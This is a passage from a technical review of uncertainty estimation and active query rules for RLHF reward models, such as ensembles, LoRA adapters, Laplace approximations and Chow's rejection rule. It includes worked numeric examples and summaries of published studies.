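The best evidence that this matters comes from *RewardUQ* (Yang, Stante and colleagues, 2026), which compared four kinds of uncertainty-aware reward model. Two of them freeze the backbone and train only the part on top of it. With a general-purpose Qwen 3 backbone, these two did worse than methods that fine-tune the whole model. They improved a great deal when the backbone was a version of Qwen 3 that other researchers had already tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. This fits the argument above, since tuning on preferences should lead the backbone to represent more of what people care about.

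The *ActiveUltraFeedback* backbone came from the same tuned family, so its small heads relied on features learned from millions of earlier comparisons. This is sensible for general chat, but in a new specialist domain, where fresh human labels would be most valuable, the backbone may not represent the features experts judge by.

Asghari and colleagues avoid part of this problem because their backbone keeps learning from new labels. But the heads' disagreement decides which pairs get labeled, and the heads cannot disagree about a feature the backbone does not represent. Pairs that could teach the backbone that feature are therefore labeled only if the heads disagree about them for some other reason. Labeling a small share of randomly chosen pairs as well would protect against this at little cost.

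### Varying the whole network with adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets ensemble members differ inside the backbone without separate copies of it. Developers freeze each large weight matrix W and train two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model uses W + BA. Each ensemble member has its own head and its own set of thin matrices, called an adapter. If W is 3,584 by 3,584, it has 12.8 million entries. With a rank of 64, B is 3,584 by 64 and A is 64 by 3,584, so together they have about 459,000 entries, or 3.6% as many.

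Adapters change how every layer processes the text, so they can pick up a feature that the original backbone drops from its final embedding. In the dosage example, one adapter might learn to use the number and another might not, and the ensemble members could then score the pair differently. But the members still share one set of pretrained weights, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models from the same pretraining run make similar mistakes.

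Adapters save memory but little scoring time. Each adapter changes the output of every layer, so each ensemble member has to process the whole answer separately. Running five members takes nearly as much computation as running five full copies. For this reason, Yang and colleagues limited their adapter ensembles to models of up to 4 billion parameters, although their study included models of up to 32 billion.

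Developers can learn a probability distribution over the weights of one adapter and draw samples from it, instead of training several adapters. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes one method that learns the average and spread of the weights during fine-tuning and another that turns an already trained adapter into a distribution without retraining. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports that its method needs 1.003 times the peak memory of ordinary LoRA and 1.229 times the training time, while an ensemble needs about three times the memory. Scoring still takes one pass per sample, and the comparison uses four samples. The tests used questions with known answers, so they don't show that the method works for reward models.

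Yang and colleagues also tested Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly zeroes part of the embedding on each pass and measures how much the result changes. They computed the reward from a policy trained with DPO, using the relationship between reward and probability ratio described earlier. All the samples share the same weights and differ only in which embedding entries are zeroed.

### Laplace approximations and distance in embedding space

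A Laplace approximation starts from one trained model and asks how far its weights could move before they fit the labels noticeably worse. It describes the plausible weights as a bell curve centered on the trained ones. For the whole model this is impossible, because the curve needs a table with one row and one column per weight, about 8 × 10¹⁹ entries for 9 billion parameters. For a linear head, which multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results, the table has only 12.8 million entries. If z is an answer's embedding, its uncertainty is

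u(z) = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), where H = λI + the sum over labeled pairs of (z₁ − z₂)(z₁ − z₂)ᵀ

Here z₁ and z₂ are the embeddings of the two answers in a pair, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a constant that controls how uncertain the model is before it has any labels.

Suppose an embedding has just two numbers, one for level of detail and one for use of tables. Raters have judged 100 pairs whose answers differ by one unit in detail and not at all in tables, and λ is 1. The uncertainty is 0.10 for an answer with one unit of detail and no tables, and 1.0 for an answer with one unit of tables and no detail. If raters then judge ten pairs that differ by one unit in tables only, the uncertainty for tables falls to 0.30. A few labels on a feature that raters have rarely compared therefore reduce uncertainty more than many extra labels on one they have compared often.

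The raters' choices don't appear in this formula. The exact version gives more weight to pairs whose outcome is close to 50/50, but Yang and colleagues drop the weights so that they can update H after each label without recomputing the whole sum. Without the weights, 100 unanimous labels and 100 evenly split labels leave the same uncertainty. This helps triggered relabeling, because the estimate won't keep triggering requests for labels on a type of question on which raters have already disagreed.

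The uncertainty of a single answer can mislead when the task is to choose pairs. Yang and colleagues get the range for a predicted choice by combining one answer's highest plausible score with the other's lowest. If two copies of the same answer each have an uncertainty of 1, and each score's range extends one unit either way, the predicted chance that one copy beats the other runs from 12% to 88%, when it must be 50%. Asghari and colleagues avoid this error by measuring the variance of the predicted choice across ensemble members, since each member gives identical answers the same score.

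Distance in embedding space is a related but simpler measure that needs no ensemble or uncertainty model. Developers compute the average embedding of the answers that raters have judged and measure how far a new answer lies from it, scaled by how much the judged answers vary in each direction. The distance can be small even if raters have never compared answers that differ in the relevant way. For example, if every judged answer is formal, a new answer's formality adds little to its distance, but the labels don't show whether people prefer formality. The Laplace estimate of uncertainty stays high in that direction because it depends on which differences raters have compared.

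Distance complements disagreement because it can flag an answer on which every ensemble member agrees. But it might not have caught the list habit that Eisenstein and colleagues found. Some of the human data already used lists, so a single list would not look unusual. Developers would be more likely to notice the change by comparing whole batches, since the average embedding should move as lists become common if the backbone represents format.

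It is less clear whether distance predicts errors in the reward. In three runs by Sahoo and colleagues, the most familiar answers came with the largest measured gap between reward and accuracy, which is a weak reason to doubt that it does.

### Filtering in a small subspace

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, let a reward model's weights vary in only 200 directions. Their method, Preference EKF, tracks the weights with an adapted extended Kalman filter, which engineers use to track quantities such as a vehicle's position from noisy measurements. Here the measurements are preference labels.

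The method first trains the model briefly on a small set of labels and finds the directions in which its weights moved most. Random directions worked about as well when there were enough of them. The filter then keeps a best guess for the position along each direction and a 200-by-200 table of uncertainties, and updates both after each label without revisiting earlier ones. To measure disagreement, the method draws 100 positions from the current estimate, each of which defines a reward model.

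Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 simulated control tasks, such as walking robots and a hand twirling a pen, with 60 labels per task. It trained about five times faster than an ensemble of five and more than forty times faster than a method that samples the last layer's weights at random. In a calibration test on one task with three random seeds, its predicted probabilities had the smallest average error of the five methods, but it came second to the ensemble on the Brier score, which measures the squared error of each prediction. When the labels came from crowd workers with differing preferences, none of the methods predicted them well. The filter fits such labels poorly because it assumes a single best answer with uncertainty spread evenly around it.

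The reward models in these tests had only two hidden layers of 64 units, and Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the method would work on very large ones. Storage is one obstacle, because the table of directions needs one number per weight for each direction. For a 9-billion-parameter model, that is 1.8 trillion numbers, equal to 200 copies of the model. Developers would probably have to apply the filter to only a head or an adapter. If they applied it to a head, it could no longer detect features that the backbone misses.

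### One model that outputs a mean and a variance

The method that needs the least compute adds a second output to an ordinary reward model, which then learns from the labels to predict both an average reward and a variance for each answer. Yang and colleagues mention several such models in their survey of earlier work and note that the variance captures aleatoric uncertainty. The model can learn a large variance for the kinds of answers that raters disagree on.

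As a trigger for new labels, the variance therefore has the same drawback as any aleatoric measure. On unfamiliar answers, the model also extrapolates the variance from familiar ones, and it can be confidently wrong about its own uncertainty. The labels constrain the variance only loosely. If raters pick answer A 73% of the time, the model could fit that with a one-point lead for A and no variance, or with a two-point lead and a variance of about 7.6 in the score difference.

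### How the methods compare

The table shows the overhead of each method for a 9-billion-parameter reward model with a 3,584-dimensional embedding, alongside the calibration evidence from this section and the previous one.

| Method | Backbone passes per answer | Extra numbers stored | Calibration evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five full copies | 5 | 36 billion | Good on summaries |
| 100 heads with prior networks | 1 | About 0.6 billion | Simpler heads tested on preference data |
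| Five LoRA adapters, rank 64 | 5 | Up to 1.6 billion | Tested on preference data |
| Laplace on a linear head | 1 | 13 million | Tested on preference data |
| Filter over 200 directions, whole model | 1 per sample | 1.8 trillion | Control tasks only |
| Mean and variance | 1 | A few thousand | Not in *RewardUQ*'s comparison |
| Embedding distance | 1 | 13 million | Does not predict choices |

Yang and colleagues ran the tests on preference data. They trained each method on three sets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons and evaluated it on RewardBench, a public test for reward models. Each model gave every answer a range of plausible scores. A prediction counted as confident if the ranges for the two answers in a pair did not overlap.

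The paper's ranking score rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 75 of 100 pairs right, 40 of them confidently, and 25 wrong, five of them confidently. With the paper's weighting, its score is 0.40/0.80 − 0.05/0.40 = 0.375. A model that was never confident would score zero, regardless of its accuracy.

The Laplace approximation on a linear head scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of small heads scored higher on the smallest dataset. The size of the backbone and its earlier training mattered more than the choice of method, so a developer may gain more from a better backbone than from a more elaborate uncertainty estimate. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which Yang and colleagues attribute to overconfidence.

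Yang and colleagues examined calibration in detail for two backbones, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The average gap between predicted and observed frequencies was below 10 percentage points for every method. The ranges had calibration errors below one point, but this is weaker evidence of good calibration than it seems, because the researchers had already discarded settings that were poorly calibrated on their validation data. Their measure also penalizes a range only when the true frequency falls outside it, so a model that always gave a range of 0% to 100% would score perfectly.

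RewardBench is also a fixed set of answers, whereas triggered relabeling needs uncertainty estimates on the new kinds of answers that emerge during training. Studies of adapters on question answering suggest that a method can handle such a shift better than its rivals and still be far too confident. *C-LoRA* (2025) introduces a method that adjusts the adapter's uncertainty to each input. On chemistry and physics questions unlike its training data, it had a lower loss than a full ensemble, with 1.31 against 1.45 in chemistry and 1.42 against 1.58 in physics. But when *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) compared methods on a larger model, C-LoRA's calibration error rose from 6.5% on the kind of question it had trained on to 26.5% in chemistry and 30.3% in physics, and its accuracy fell from 87% to 46% and 40%.

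Developers choosing what to label also need to know whether the answers the reward model is most uncertain about are the ones it scores wrongly. Gleave and Irving found only a weak correlation between uncertainty and error in full ensembles. Yang and colleagues' closest measure is the share of predictions that were confident and wrong, which depends on both the quality of the uncertainty estimate and the accuracy of the model. They left reinforcement learning out of their study to separate its effects from those of the uncertainty estimates.

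Repeating Gleave and Irving's measurement for the heads, the Laplace estimate and the distance score would take little compute, because all three use embeddings from the same pass through a frozen backbone. A single set of answers could test them all. The answers should come from a policy partway through training, with gold scores to show where the reward model is wrong. If the heads' disagreement tracked those errors less well than an adapter ensemble's did, the difference would show how much uncertainty the heads miss because they share a backbone.

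## Rules for choosing which answers to send to raters

If a policy writes 100 answers to a prompt, raters could compare 4,950 pairs, but developers can usually pay for only one or two comparisons. An uncertainty estimate narrows the choice but doesn't determine which pairs to send. Some query rules pick the pairs for which the reward model's predicted preference is closest to 50/50, and others pick the pairs on which the model is most confident.

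### Disagreement among three networks

Much later work starts from the rule of Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained simulated robots and Atari game players on people's comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. Their reward model was an ensemble of three networks, each fitted to a different random resample of the labels. They chose the clips in three steps:

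1. Draw ten times as many pairs of clips as raters will compare.
2. Have each network predict the probability that a person prefers the first clip in each pair.
3. Send raters the tenth of the pairs on which the three predictions have the highest variance.

With 700 labels per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The Atari results were more uneven. The policies matched ordinary reinforcement learning on some games, but on Qbert the policy trained on human labels never beat the first level.

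Christiano and colleagues then replaced the disagreement rule with random choice, using the same number of labels from a simulated rater. The effect varied across tasks, and in some of them choosing by disagreement made the policy worse. They call their rule "a crude approximation" and say that the ideal query is the one whose answer has the highest expected value. The small size of the ensemble may partly explain the poor results. Hahami and colleagues calculate the error of a variance estimated from five members, and the same calculation for three members gives a relative error of about 100%, so many pairs in the top tenth would be there by chance.

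The timing of the labels had a clearer effect. When all the labels came from the beginning of training, the policies did poorly on the true reward. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the policy trains, though their method requested labels less often as training went on.

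Disagreement sampling remained popular for control tasks. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) uses it in every experiment because it had produced the best policies most reliably in an earlier comparison of query rules.

### Rules that need only scores

Near-tie sampling, also known as margin sampling, needs a single reward model:

1. Score every candidate answer.
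2. Compute the gap between the two scores in each pair.
3. Send raters the pair with the smallest gap.

Infomax, as Dwaracherla and colleagues call it, applies Christiano and colleagues' idea to language models. It needs an ensemble or another source of varied scores:

1. For each pair, turn every member's score gap into a choice probability with the Bradley-Terry formula.
2. Compute the variance of these probabilities across the members.
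3. Send raters the pair with the highest variance.

The two rules can treat the same pairs very differently. Suppose five members predict the chance that a rater picks the first answer in each of two pairs:

| Pair | Members' predictions | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

Suppose every reward model in an ensemble predicts that raters will split evenly on one pair of answers, such as a choice between lentil soup and chili. On a second pair, the models disagree, but their predictions also average to an even split. Near-tie sampling ranks the two pairs equally. Infomax picks the second, because the disagreement points to missing data, whereas more labels would probably not settle the first.

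Near-tie sampling also tends to pick two answers that say almost the same thing, since their scores are close. Infomax avoids such pairs because every ensemble member gives each answer a probability near 50% of being preferred.

Both rules ignore whether either answer is any good. Double Thompson sampling concentrates on likely winners instead:

1. Pick an ensemble member at random and take the answer it scores highest.
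2. Pick another member at random and take its highest-scoring answer.
3. If the two answers are the same, repeat step 2. After a fixed number of tries, draw the second answer at random from all the candidates.

Boltzmann exploration also favors good answers but needs only one reward model. It samples two answers with probabilities proportional to e^(score/τ). A very high temperature τ gives every answer nearly the same chance, while a very low one selects the top two.

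To compare the four rules, take answers A and B from the earlier worked example and add two poor answers, C and D:

| Answer | Member scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 3.5, 1.0, 4.2, 0.8, 3.0 | 2.5 |
| C | −1, −5, −1, −5, −3 | −3.0 |
| D | −3, −3, −3, −3, −3 | −3.0 |

Near-tie sampling picks C and D because their mean scores are equal. Infomax also picks them, because the variance of the predicted choice is 0.116 for that pair and 0.084 for A and B. Yet every ensemble member scores both C and D far below A. Double Thompson sampling picks A and B, since three members rank B first and two rank A first. Boltzmann exploration at a temperature of 1 picks A and B about 98% of the time.

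Dwaracherla and colleagues object that infomax can use labels to refine the score of an answer that earlier labels have already shown to be poor. In their experiments, double Thompson sampling needed fewer labels than infomax or Boltzmann exploration to reach the same performance. Their test suits double Thompson sampling well, because they judged each reward model only by the answer it ranked highest among 100 candidates. A policy trained with PPO also learns from the low scores of its worse answers, so errors in those scores may matter more for PPO.

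The random draw in double Thompson sampling can also expose an error that all the members share. Suppose one of the 100 candidates is a list, and every member greatly overrates lists. Infomax is unlikely to select it, because every member predicts that it beats the others. Double Thompson sampling takes it as the first answer and, since no member ranks anything higher, pairs it with a random one. If the rater prefers the random answer, the label contradicts every member's prediction. If most of the candidates are lists, however, the random answer will usually be a list too, and the comparison won't expose the error.

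### Asking where the model is most confident

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, propose nearly the opposite of near-tie sampling. They train with DPO, so they compute an answer's implicit reward from how much more likely the policy has become to write it. Their full rule also uses the policy's entropy on a prompt, which measures how varied its answers are. For summaries of Reddit posts, they ran it with these settings:

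1. Draw 8,192 prompts and estimate the policy's entropy on each from eight sampled answers.
2. Keep the 2,048 prompts with the highest entropy and write two answers to each.
3. Send the 128 pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward to the judge.

The aim is to find pairs on which the policy's implicit reward is confidently wrong. DPO gives a label more weight the less likely it was under the implicit reward. If the reward favors one answer by three points, a label that agrees gets a weight of about 0.05 and a label that disagrees gets about 0.95. Muldrew and colleagues found many confident mistakes among the pairs their rule selected, whereas randomly chosen pairs were spread fairly evenly across the range of predictions.

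The rule can't rank answer pairs before training, because the policy is still identical to the starting policy, so all implicit rewards and the gaps between them are zero. Consistent with this, Muldrew and colleagues saw no difference between the rules after only the first 128 labels.

The entropy step added little. On movie reviews, the policy beat the starting policy in 92% of comparisons after 768 labels with the entropy step and in 90% without it. On summarization, after 512 labels, its summaries beat human-written ones 59% of the time with the step and 60% without. Muldrew and colleagues therefore recommend using the reward gap alone. *Random Is Hard to Beat* tests the two-stage rule on newer models and finds that it has difficulty beating random choice, as the title suggests.

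Rater mistakes are a bigger problem for this rule than for the others. The labels came from GPT-4, which gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time when asked twice. Suppose instead that human raters mislabel 5% of obvious pairs and that the model's confident predictions are right 98% of the time. About seven in ten of the labels that contradict those predictions would be mistakes, and DPO would give them the greatest weight. Christiano and colleagues protected their reward model from this by assuming that 10% of choices are random, so a single surprising label could not move the scores very far.

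### Asking about differences raters have rarely compared

Optimal-design rules, borrowed from the statistics of experiments, measure how much a label would tell the developer about the reward model's weights. For a reward model with a linear head, Liu and colleagues give the information from one comparison as

p(1 − p) × (z₁ − z₂)(z₁ − z₂)ᵀ

where z₁ and z₂ are again the two answers' embeddings and p is the probability that a rater picks the first. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even split, 0.20 when p is 73% and 0.05 when p is 95%. A useful comparison therefore has an uncertain outcome and two answers that differ a lot.

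The most popular version, D-optimal design, builds a batch one pair at a time:

1. Add up the information from all the labels so far in a matrix H.
2. For each candidate pair, compute how much its information would increase the logarithm of H's determinant.
3. Add the pair with the largest increase to the batch, update H and repeat until the batch is full.

A larger determinant means a smaller range of plausible weights. A related rule, G-optimal design, targets the pair whose score gap has the largest variance. Liu and colleagues also describe a simpler version that picks the pair with the highest variance in r(A) − r(B). These rules tend to choose pairs that differ in ways raters have seldom compared. They need embeddings and a head whose uncertainty developers can calculate, for example with the Laplace approximation described earlier. Liu and colleagues caution that researchers have not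 fully studied how well such approximations work for reward models built from deep networks.

A wide uncertainty range doesn't always mean that a pair needs a label. Suppose the reward model estimates that A scores 2 to 6 points higher than B, and that C scores between half a point lower and half a point higher than D. G-optimal design selects A and B because their range is four times as wide. But A scores higher than B across that whole range, so a label on C and D would be more likely to settle which answer people prefer.

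### Whether near ties are worth a label

Zhao and Jun make this last point the basis of their method in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. They describe pairs with small reward differences as the most ambiguous and therefore informative. Their practical rule gives each pair the value

half the width of its plausible range − the size of its estimated gap

and asks about the pair with the highest value. For A and B above, this is 2 − 4 = −2. For C and D, it is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, so C and D go to raters. A negative value means that the ranking is already clear, which could also serve as a reason not to ask. Because the width counts too, this rule picks the second pair in the earlier two-pair example, unlike plain near-tie sampling.

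*AIR* (2025), an analysis of what makes preference datasets useful, gives less support for choosing near ties. Policies trained with DPO performed best when the two answers' quality scores differed by 2 or 3 points. Average performance was 1.29 points lower with smaller gaps, which the researchers attributed to noise, and 5.42 points lower with larger gaps, which they attributed to overfitting. The loss from near ties was small, so the results are stronger evidence against pairs with large gaps.

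Part of the disagreement arises because "near tie" has two meanings. Zhao and Jun's rule uses the gap the model estimates before anyone labels the pair, while *AIR* measures the gap between scores the answers have already received. On average, a label changes the model's score gap in proportion to the true probability that raters prefer the first answer minus the predicted probability. If the model predicts 50% and raters would pick the first answer 90% of the time, labels move the gap in the right direction on average. If raters would pick it 50% of the time, as predicted, the changes average to zero and the labels add only noise.

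Two answers can also be truly tied either because they are nearly identical or because their different merits balance, as when a long, thorough answer ties with a short, clear one. Suppose an embedding has one number for thoroughness and one for brevity. If the nearly identical answers differ by 0.1 in thoroughness only, the information formula gives a total of 0.0025. If the thorough and clear answers differ by one unit in each number, it gives 0.5, which is 200 times as much. Labels on the second pair would show how raters trade thoroughness against brevity, which helps the reward model score many other answers.

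That benefit depends on Zhao and Jun's assumption that the reward is a fixed weighted sum of features, which lets labels on one pair inform predictions about others. The case against near ties is stronger when a large network trains on one label per pair, because it can memorize a random choice as if it were a real preference. Letting raters mark ties can reduce this problem. Christiano and colleagues did this and trained the reward model to predict 50% for tied pairs. In their Atari experiments with a simulated rater, ties still gave the reward model significant information as long as they were not too common.

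Zhao and Jun also tested the rules on a public dataset of human preferences, training a linear head on frozen embeddings. They measured how often the reward model agreed with held-out human choices and how well it picked the best of eight answers, as judged by two larger reward models. Near-tie sampling did poorly at first, probably because the early estimates of the gaps were unreliable, but caught up later. D-optimal design did well early and improved more slowly after that. Their combined rule was consistently the best.

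### What the theorems guarantee

Zhao and Jun prove bounds on label complexity, which here is the number of labels a rule needs to rank every pair in a fixed pool correctly with a chosen level of confidence. They assume that the reward is linear in known features, that labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula or a similar one, and that no pair is exactly tied. They also assume that developers can ask about the same pair many times and get an independent answer each time.

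The choice of rule can greatly change how many labels are needed. Suppose there are 100 pairs, each testing a different feature. In 99 of them the better answer leads by one point, and in the last it leads by only 0.1. If developers want to be 95% sure that the majority of raters picks the better answer, a rough calculation gives about 10 labels for each one-point pair and 1,080 for the close one. A G-optimal rule spreads its labels almost evenly, so it needs about 108,000. A rule that stops labeling each pair once it is settled needs about 2,070. If the example had d pairs and the closest had a gap of ε, the G-optimal total would grow like d/ε² and the other like d + 1/ε².

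More than half of those 2,070 labels go to the pair that matters least. The policy loses 0.1 points if it picks the wrong answer there, compared with a full point for a mistake on any other pair. The theorem treats both errors equally. The rule would never stop on an exact tie, so the proof has to assume there are no ties. Zhao and Jun leave open how the reward model's accuracy affects the policy trained on it.

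They also show that their more elaborate algorithm needs close to the fewest labels any rule could need when the true gaps are small. If no true gap is larger than three points, the main part of its bound is at most 2.8 times that minimum, ignoring logarithmic terms and fixed constants. If gaps can be as large as eight points, the factor can reach 370, because labels on such lopsided pairs carry almost no information.

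These guarantees are not a practical guide to how many labels to buy. The algorithm's warm-up stage grows with the square of the number of features, and with 1,000 features the formula calls for more than a billion labels. After its main stage, the algorithm repeats every question from that stage and fits the final reward model to the new answers, because the proof requires that earlier labels not influence which questions the model learns from. Zhao and Jun tested this algorithm only on synthetic data and used the simpler rule on real preferences. The proofs also assume a fixed pool of pairs, whereas in RLHF the policy keeps generating new answers.

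### Choosing prompts, candidates and raters

Most of these rules choose a pair of answers for a prompt that has already been chosen. Dwaracherla and colleagues draw 32 prompts at random in each round and pick one pair for each. Developers could instead find the best pair for each of a thousand prompts and send raters the 32 pairs with the highest variance. This would avoid using labels on prompts where the ensemble members agree about every pair, but it might send raters 32 versions of the same difficult question.

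Muldrew and colleagues' entropy step chooses prompts without using the reward. A request for a poem has high entropy because there are many possible poems, even if the reward model can score them accurately. The entropy estimate is also a sum over every word of an answer, so prompts that call for long answers tend to rank higher, even when the policy is no less certain about each word.

Results also depend on which models write the candidate answers. *AIR* found that pairs worked best when one answer came from the policy being trained and the other from a different model, and when the better answer had a high score. *ActiveUltraFeedback* compares rules like double Thompson sampling with "delta learning" rules, which build on the idea of pairing answers from a stronger and a weaker model. A large model usually writes better answers than a small one from the same family, so a developer can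 often guess the preferred answer without a label. That makes the pair useful for training a policy, but the reward model may learn little from it about close calls.

Developers can also choose the rater. Liu and colleagues describe models that multiply the score gap between two answers by a reliability number β for each rater, so that a rater with a higher β picks the better answer more often. On a near tie, a label from a rater with β = 1 carries four times as much information about the reward as one from a rater with β = 0.5. On a pair with a four-point gap, the less reliable rater's label carries about 50% more, because the more reliable rater's choice is almost certain in advance. This comparison requires knowing each rater's β, and Liu and colleagues note that many methods treat β as constant even though a rater may be an expert on one subject and a novice on another.

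### Avoiding redundant questions in a batch

Raters take time to answer, so developers collect labels in batches, and the best 50 pairs taken one at a time may not make the best batch of 50. Suppose infomax has three candidates and can ask about two of them:

| Pair | Members' predictions | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.100 |
| 2, a near copy of pair 1 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.100 |
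| 3 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.072 |

Ranking by variance selects pairs 1 and 2, but a label on pair 1 also provides evidence about pair 2. If the rater picks the first answer in pair 1, weighting each ensemble member by the probability it gave to that choice lowers the variance for pair 2 to 0.060 and leaves pair 3 at 0.072. The variances are the same if the rater picks the other answer, so developers can calculate before collecting any labels that pair 3 is the better second pair to send.

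D-optimal design makes this kind of adjustment automatically. Suppose the earlier embedding, with one number for detail and one for tables, also has one for humor, and raters have judged 100 pairs that differ only in detail. Without the p(1 − p) weights, the first pair about tables adds 0.69 to the logarithm of the determinant, and a second adds 0.41. The first pair about humor also adds 0.69, while another pair about detail adds only 0.01. A batch of four would therefore contain two pairs about tables and two about humor. As with the unweighted Laplace estimate, this calculation does not depend on the raters' choices, so the rule can fill the batch before any labels arrive.

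A simpler approach is to group similar pairs by their embeddings and take the most uncertain pair from each group, or to allow only one pair per prompt. Muldrew and colleagues take the top 128 pairs from a single ranking without checking for similarity, and suggest measuring diversity within a batch as future work. Zhao and Jun's batches of 50 don't account for overlap either, though in their experiments the head trained on fixed embeddings of existing answers. Overlap should be a bigger problem in a loop that labels the policy's own answers, because a policy with a new habit, such as writing lists, will show it on many prompts at once. Pairs that show the habit will then fill much of the ranking, even though the reward model could learn most of what it needs from a small share of them.

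## Deciding when a human must be asked

A query rule ranks pairs, but deciding whether to label even the top pair requires a threshold, set by weighing the cost of the label against the harm of training on a wrong prediction. Statisticians have studied this trade-off for decades, but their methods assume that new cases resemble old ones, and in RLHF the cases keep changing as the policy changes.

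### Chow's rule

The basic result dates from 1970 and is called Chow's rule. Suppose the reward model prefers answer A to answer B and gives A a probability p of being a rater's choice. Accepting the prediction produces 1 − p errors on average. Asking a rater costs a fixed amount c, measured in errors, so c = 0.2 means that five labels cost as much as one wrong prediction. If the rater is always right, asking is cheaper whenever

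1 − p > c

With c = 0.2, developers should ask a human whenever the model's confidence is below 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the same case using one answer's chance of winning, and a human is asked when that chance is between 20% and 80%. An 80% chance of winning corresponds to a Bradley-Terry score gap of 1.39. Choosing the lower-cost option for each pair also minimizes total cost, as long as the decision on one pair doesn't affect the others.

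*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) generalizes the rule by replacing the probability of error with the expected loss, so a more damaging mistake justifies asking a human at higher confidence. The penalty for asking can also vary from case to case, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). If developers would accept a 40% chance of error to avoid asking a pharmacist, but only a 10% chance to avoid asking a general rater, they should ask the pharmacist below 60% confidence and the general rater below 90%.

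Chow's rule doesn't need exact probabilities, but errors that cross the threshold matter. With a threshold of 80%, the decision is the same whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule stops giving the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A developer could similarly set a threshold for each kind of answer. If the reward model assigns 90% confidence to its predictions on very long answers but is right only 70% of the time, a single threshold of 80% would accept those predictions, while a threshold of 95% for long answers would send them to raters.

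### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage and selective risk describe the effect of any threshold. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), by Geifman and El-Yaniv, defines coverage as the share of cases the model decides itself and selective risk as its average loss on those cases, which here is its error rate. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) credits the curve to El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010).

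Suppose a reward model judges 100 pairs, 20 each at 95%, 85%, 75%, 65% and 55% confidence, and is right exactly as often as it claims. With labels costing 0.2 errors each and raters who are always right, the thresholds compare as follows:

| Ask below | Labels | Coverage | Selective risk | Errors plus label cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 100% | 25% | 25 |
| 60% | 20 | 80% | 20% | 20 |
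| 70% | 40 | 60% | 15% | 17 |
| 80% | 60 | 40% | 10% | 16 |
| 90% | 80 | 20% | 5% | 17 |
| Always | 100 | 0% | none | 20 |

The total is lowest at 80%, as Chow's rule predicts, and it is only slightly higher at 70% or 90%.

Someone who can't assign a penalty to errors can set a maximum selective risk (the model's error rate on the pairs it labels itself) and maximize coverage (the share of pairs it labels), or set a minimum coverage and minimize selective risk. The 2024 benchmark paper describes both options. A label budget sets a minimum coverage. With 40 human labels per 100 pairs, coverage is 60% and the model's error rate on the other 60 pairs is 15%.

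A fixed budget and a fixed threshold behave differently when the reward model gets worse. Suppose that after more training, 20 pairs are at 95% confidence, 20 at 75% and 60 at 55%. Under the fixed budget, raters still label 40 pairs, and the error rate on the other 60 rises from 15% to 25% with no visible change in the loop. Under a fixed threshold of 80%, the error rate on accepted pairs stays low, but requests rise from 60 to 80. The request rate under a fixed threshold is therefore a rough gauge of drift, as long as the model's confidence falls when its accuracy does. The overoptimization experiments give reason to doubt that confidence always falls with accuracy.

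### When the rater can be wrong

Chow's rule treats the human answer as the truth. Learning to defer drops that assumption and compares the model's mistakes with the human's. If h is the chance that the rater is wrong about a pair, asking costs c + h, and developers should ask only when

1 − p > c + h

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) likewise includes both the cost of review and the expert's error rate in its break-even thresholds. The reward model is at 50% on the two drug answers that differ only in the dose. At c = 0.2, a pharmacist who errs 2% of the time is worth asking, because 0.5 is more than 0.2 + 0.02 = 0.22. A layperson who errs 45% of the time is not worth asking, because 0.5 is less than 0.2 + 0.45 = 0.65.

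Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, use samples of an expert's decisions to train a classifier and a rejector, which decides which cases go to the expert. They treat this as a classification problem in which some mistakes count more than others, and design a training loss that extends the usual one for classifiers. The rejector can learn that an expert is unreliable on some type of case and leave that type with the classifier, even if the classifier isn't confident.

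This method is hard to apply to RLHF. The rejector has to learn from cases where both the right answer and the expert's answer are known, but the only standard for a preference is what other people would choose. So developers would have to collect several labels per pair to find out how often one rater agrees with the rest. Training the classifier and the rejector together also lets the classifier do badly on cases that go to the expert. That won't work for a reward model, which has to score every answer during training, including the thousands that no rater sees.

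If the goal is to predict what another rater would choose, one rater's label is wrong about 27% of the time on average, judging by the agreement among InstructGPT's raters. With c = 0.2, asking makes sense only when the reward model's error rate is above 47%, meaning its confidence is below 53%, so a noisy label is almost never worth requesting for its effect on a single pair.

The case for asking has to rest on what the label teaches the reward model about other answers. As a rough formula, if the model could apply the rater's answer to k similar pairs, ask when

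k × (1 − p − h) > c

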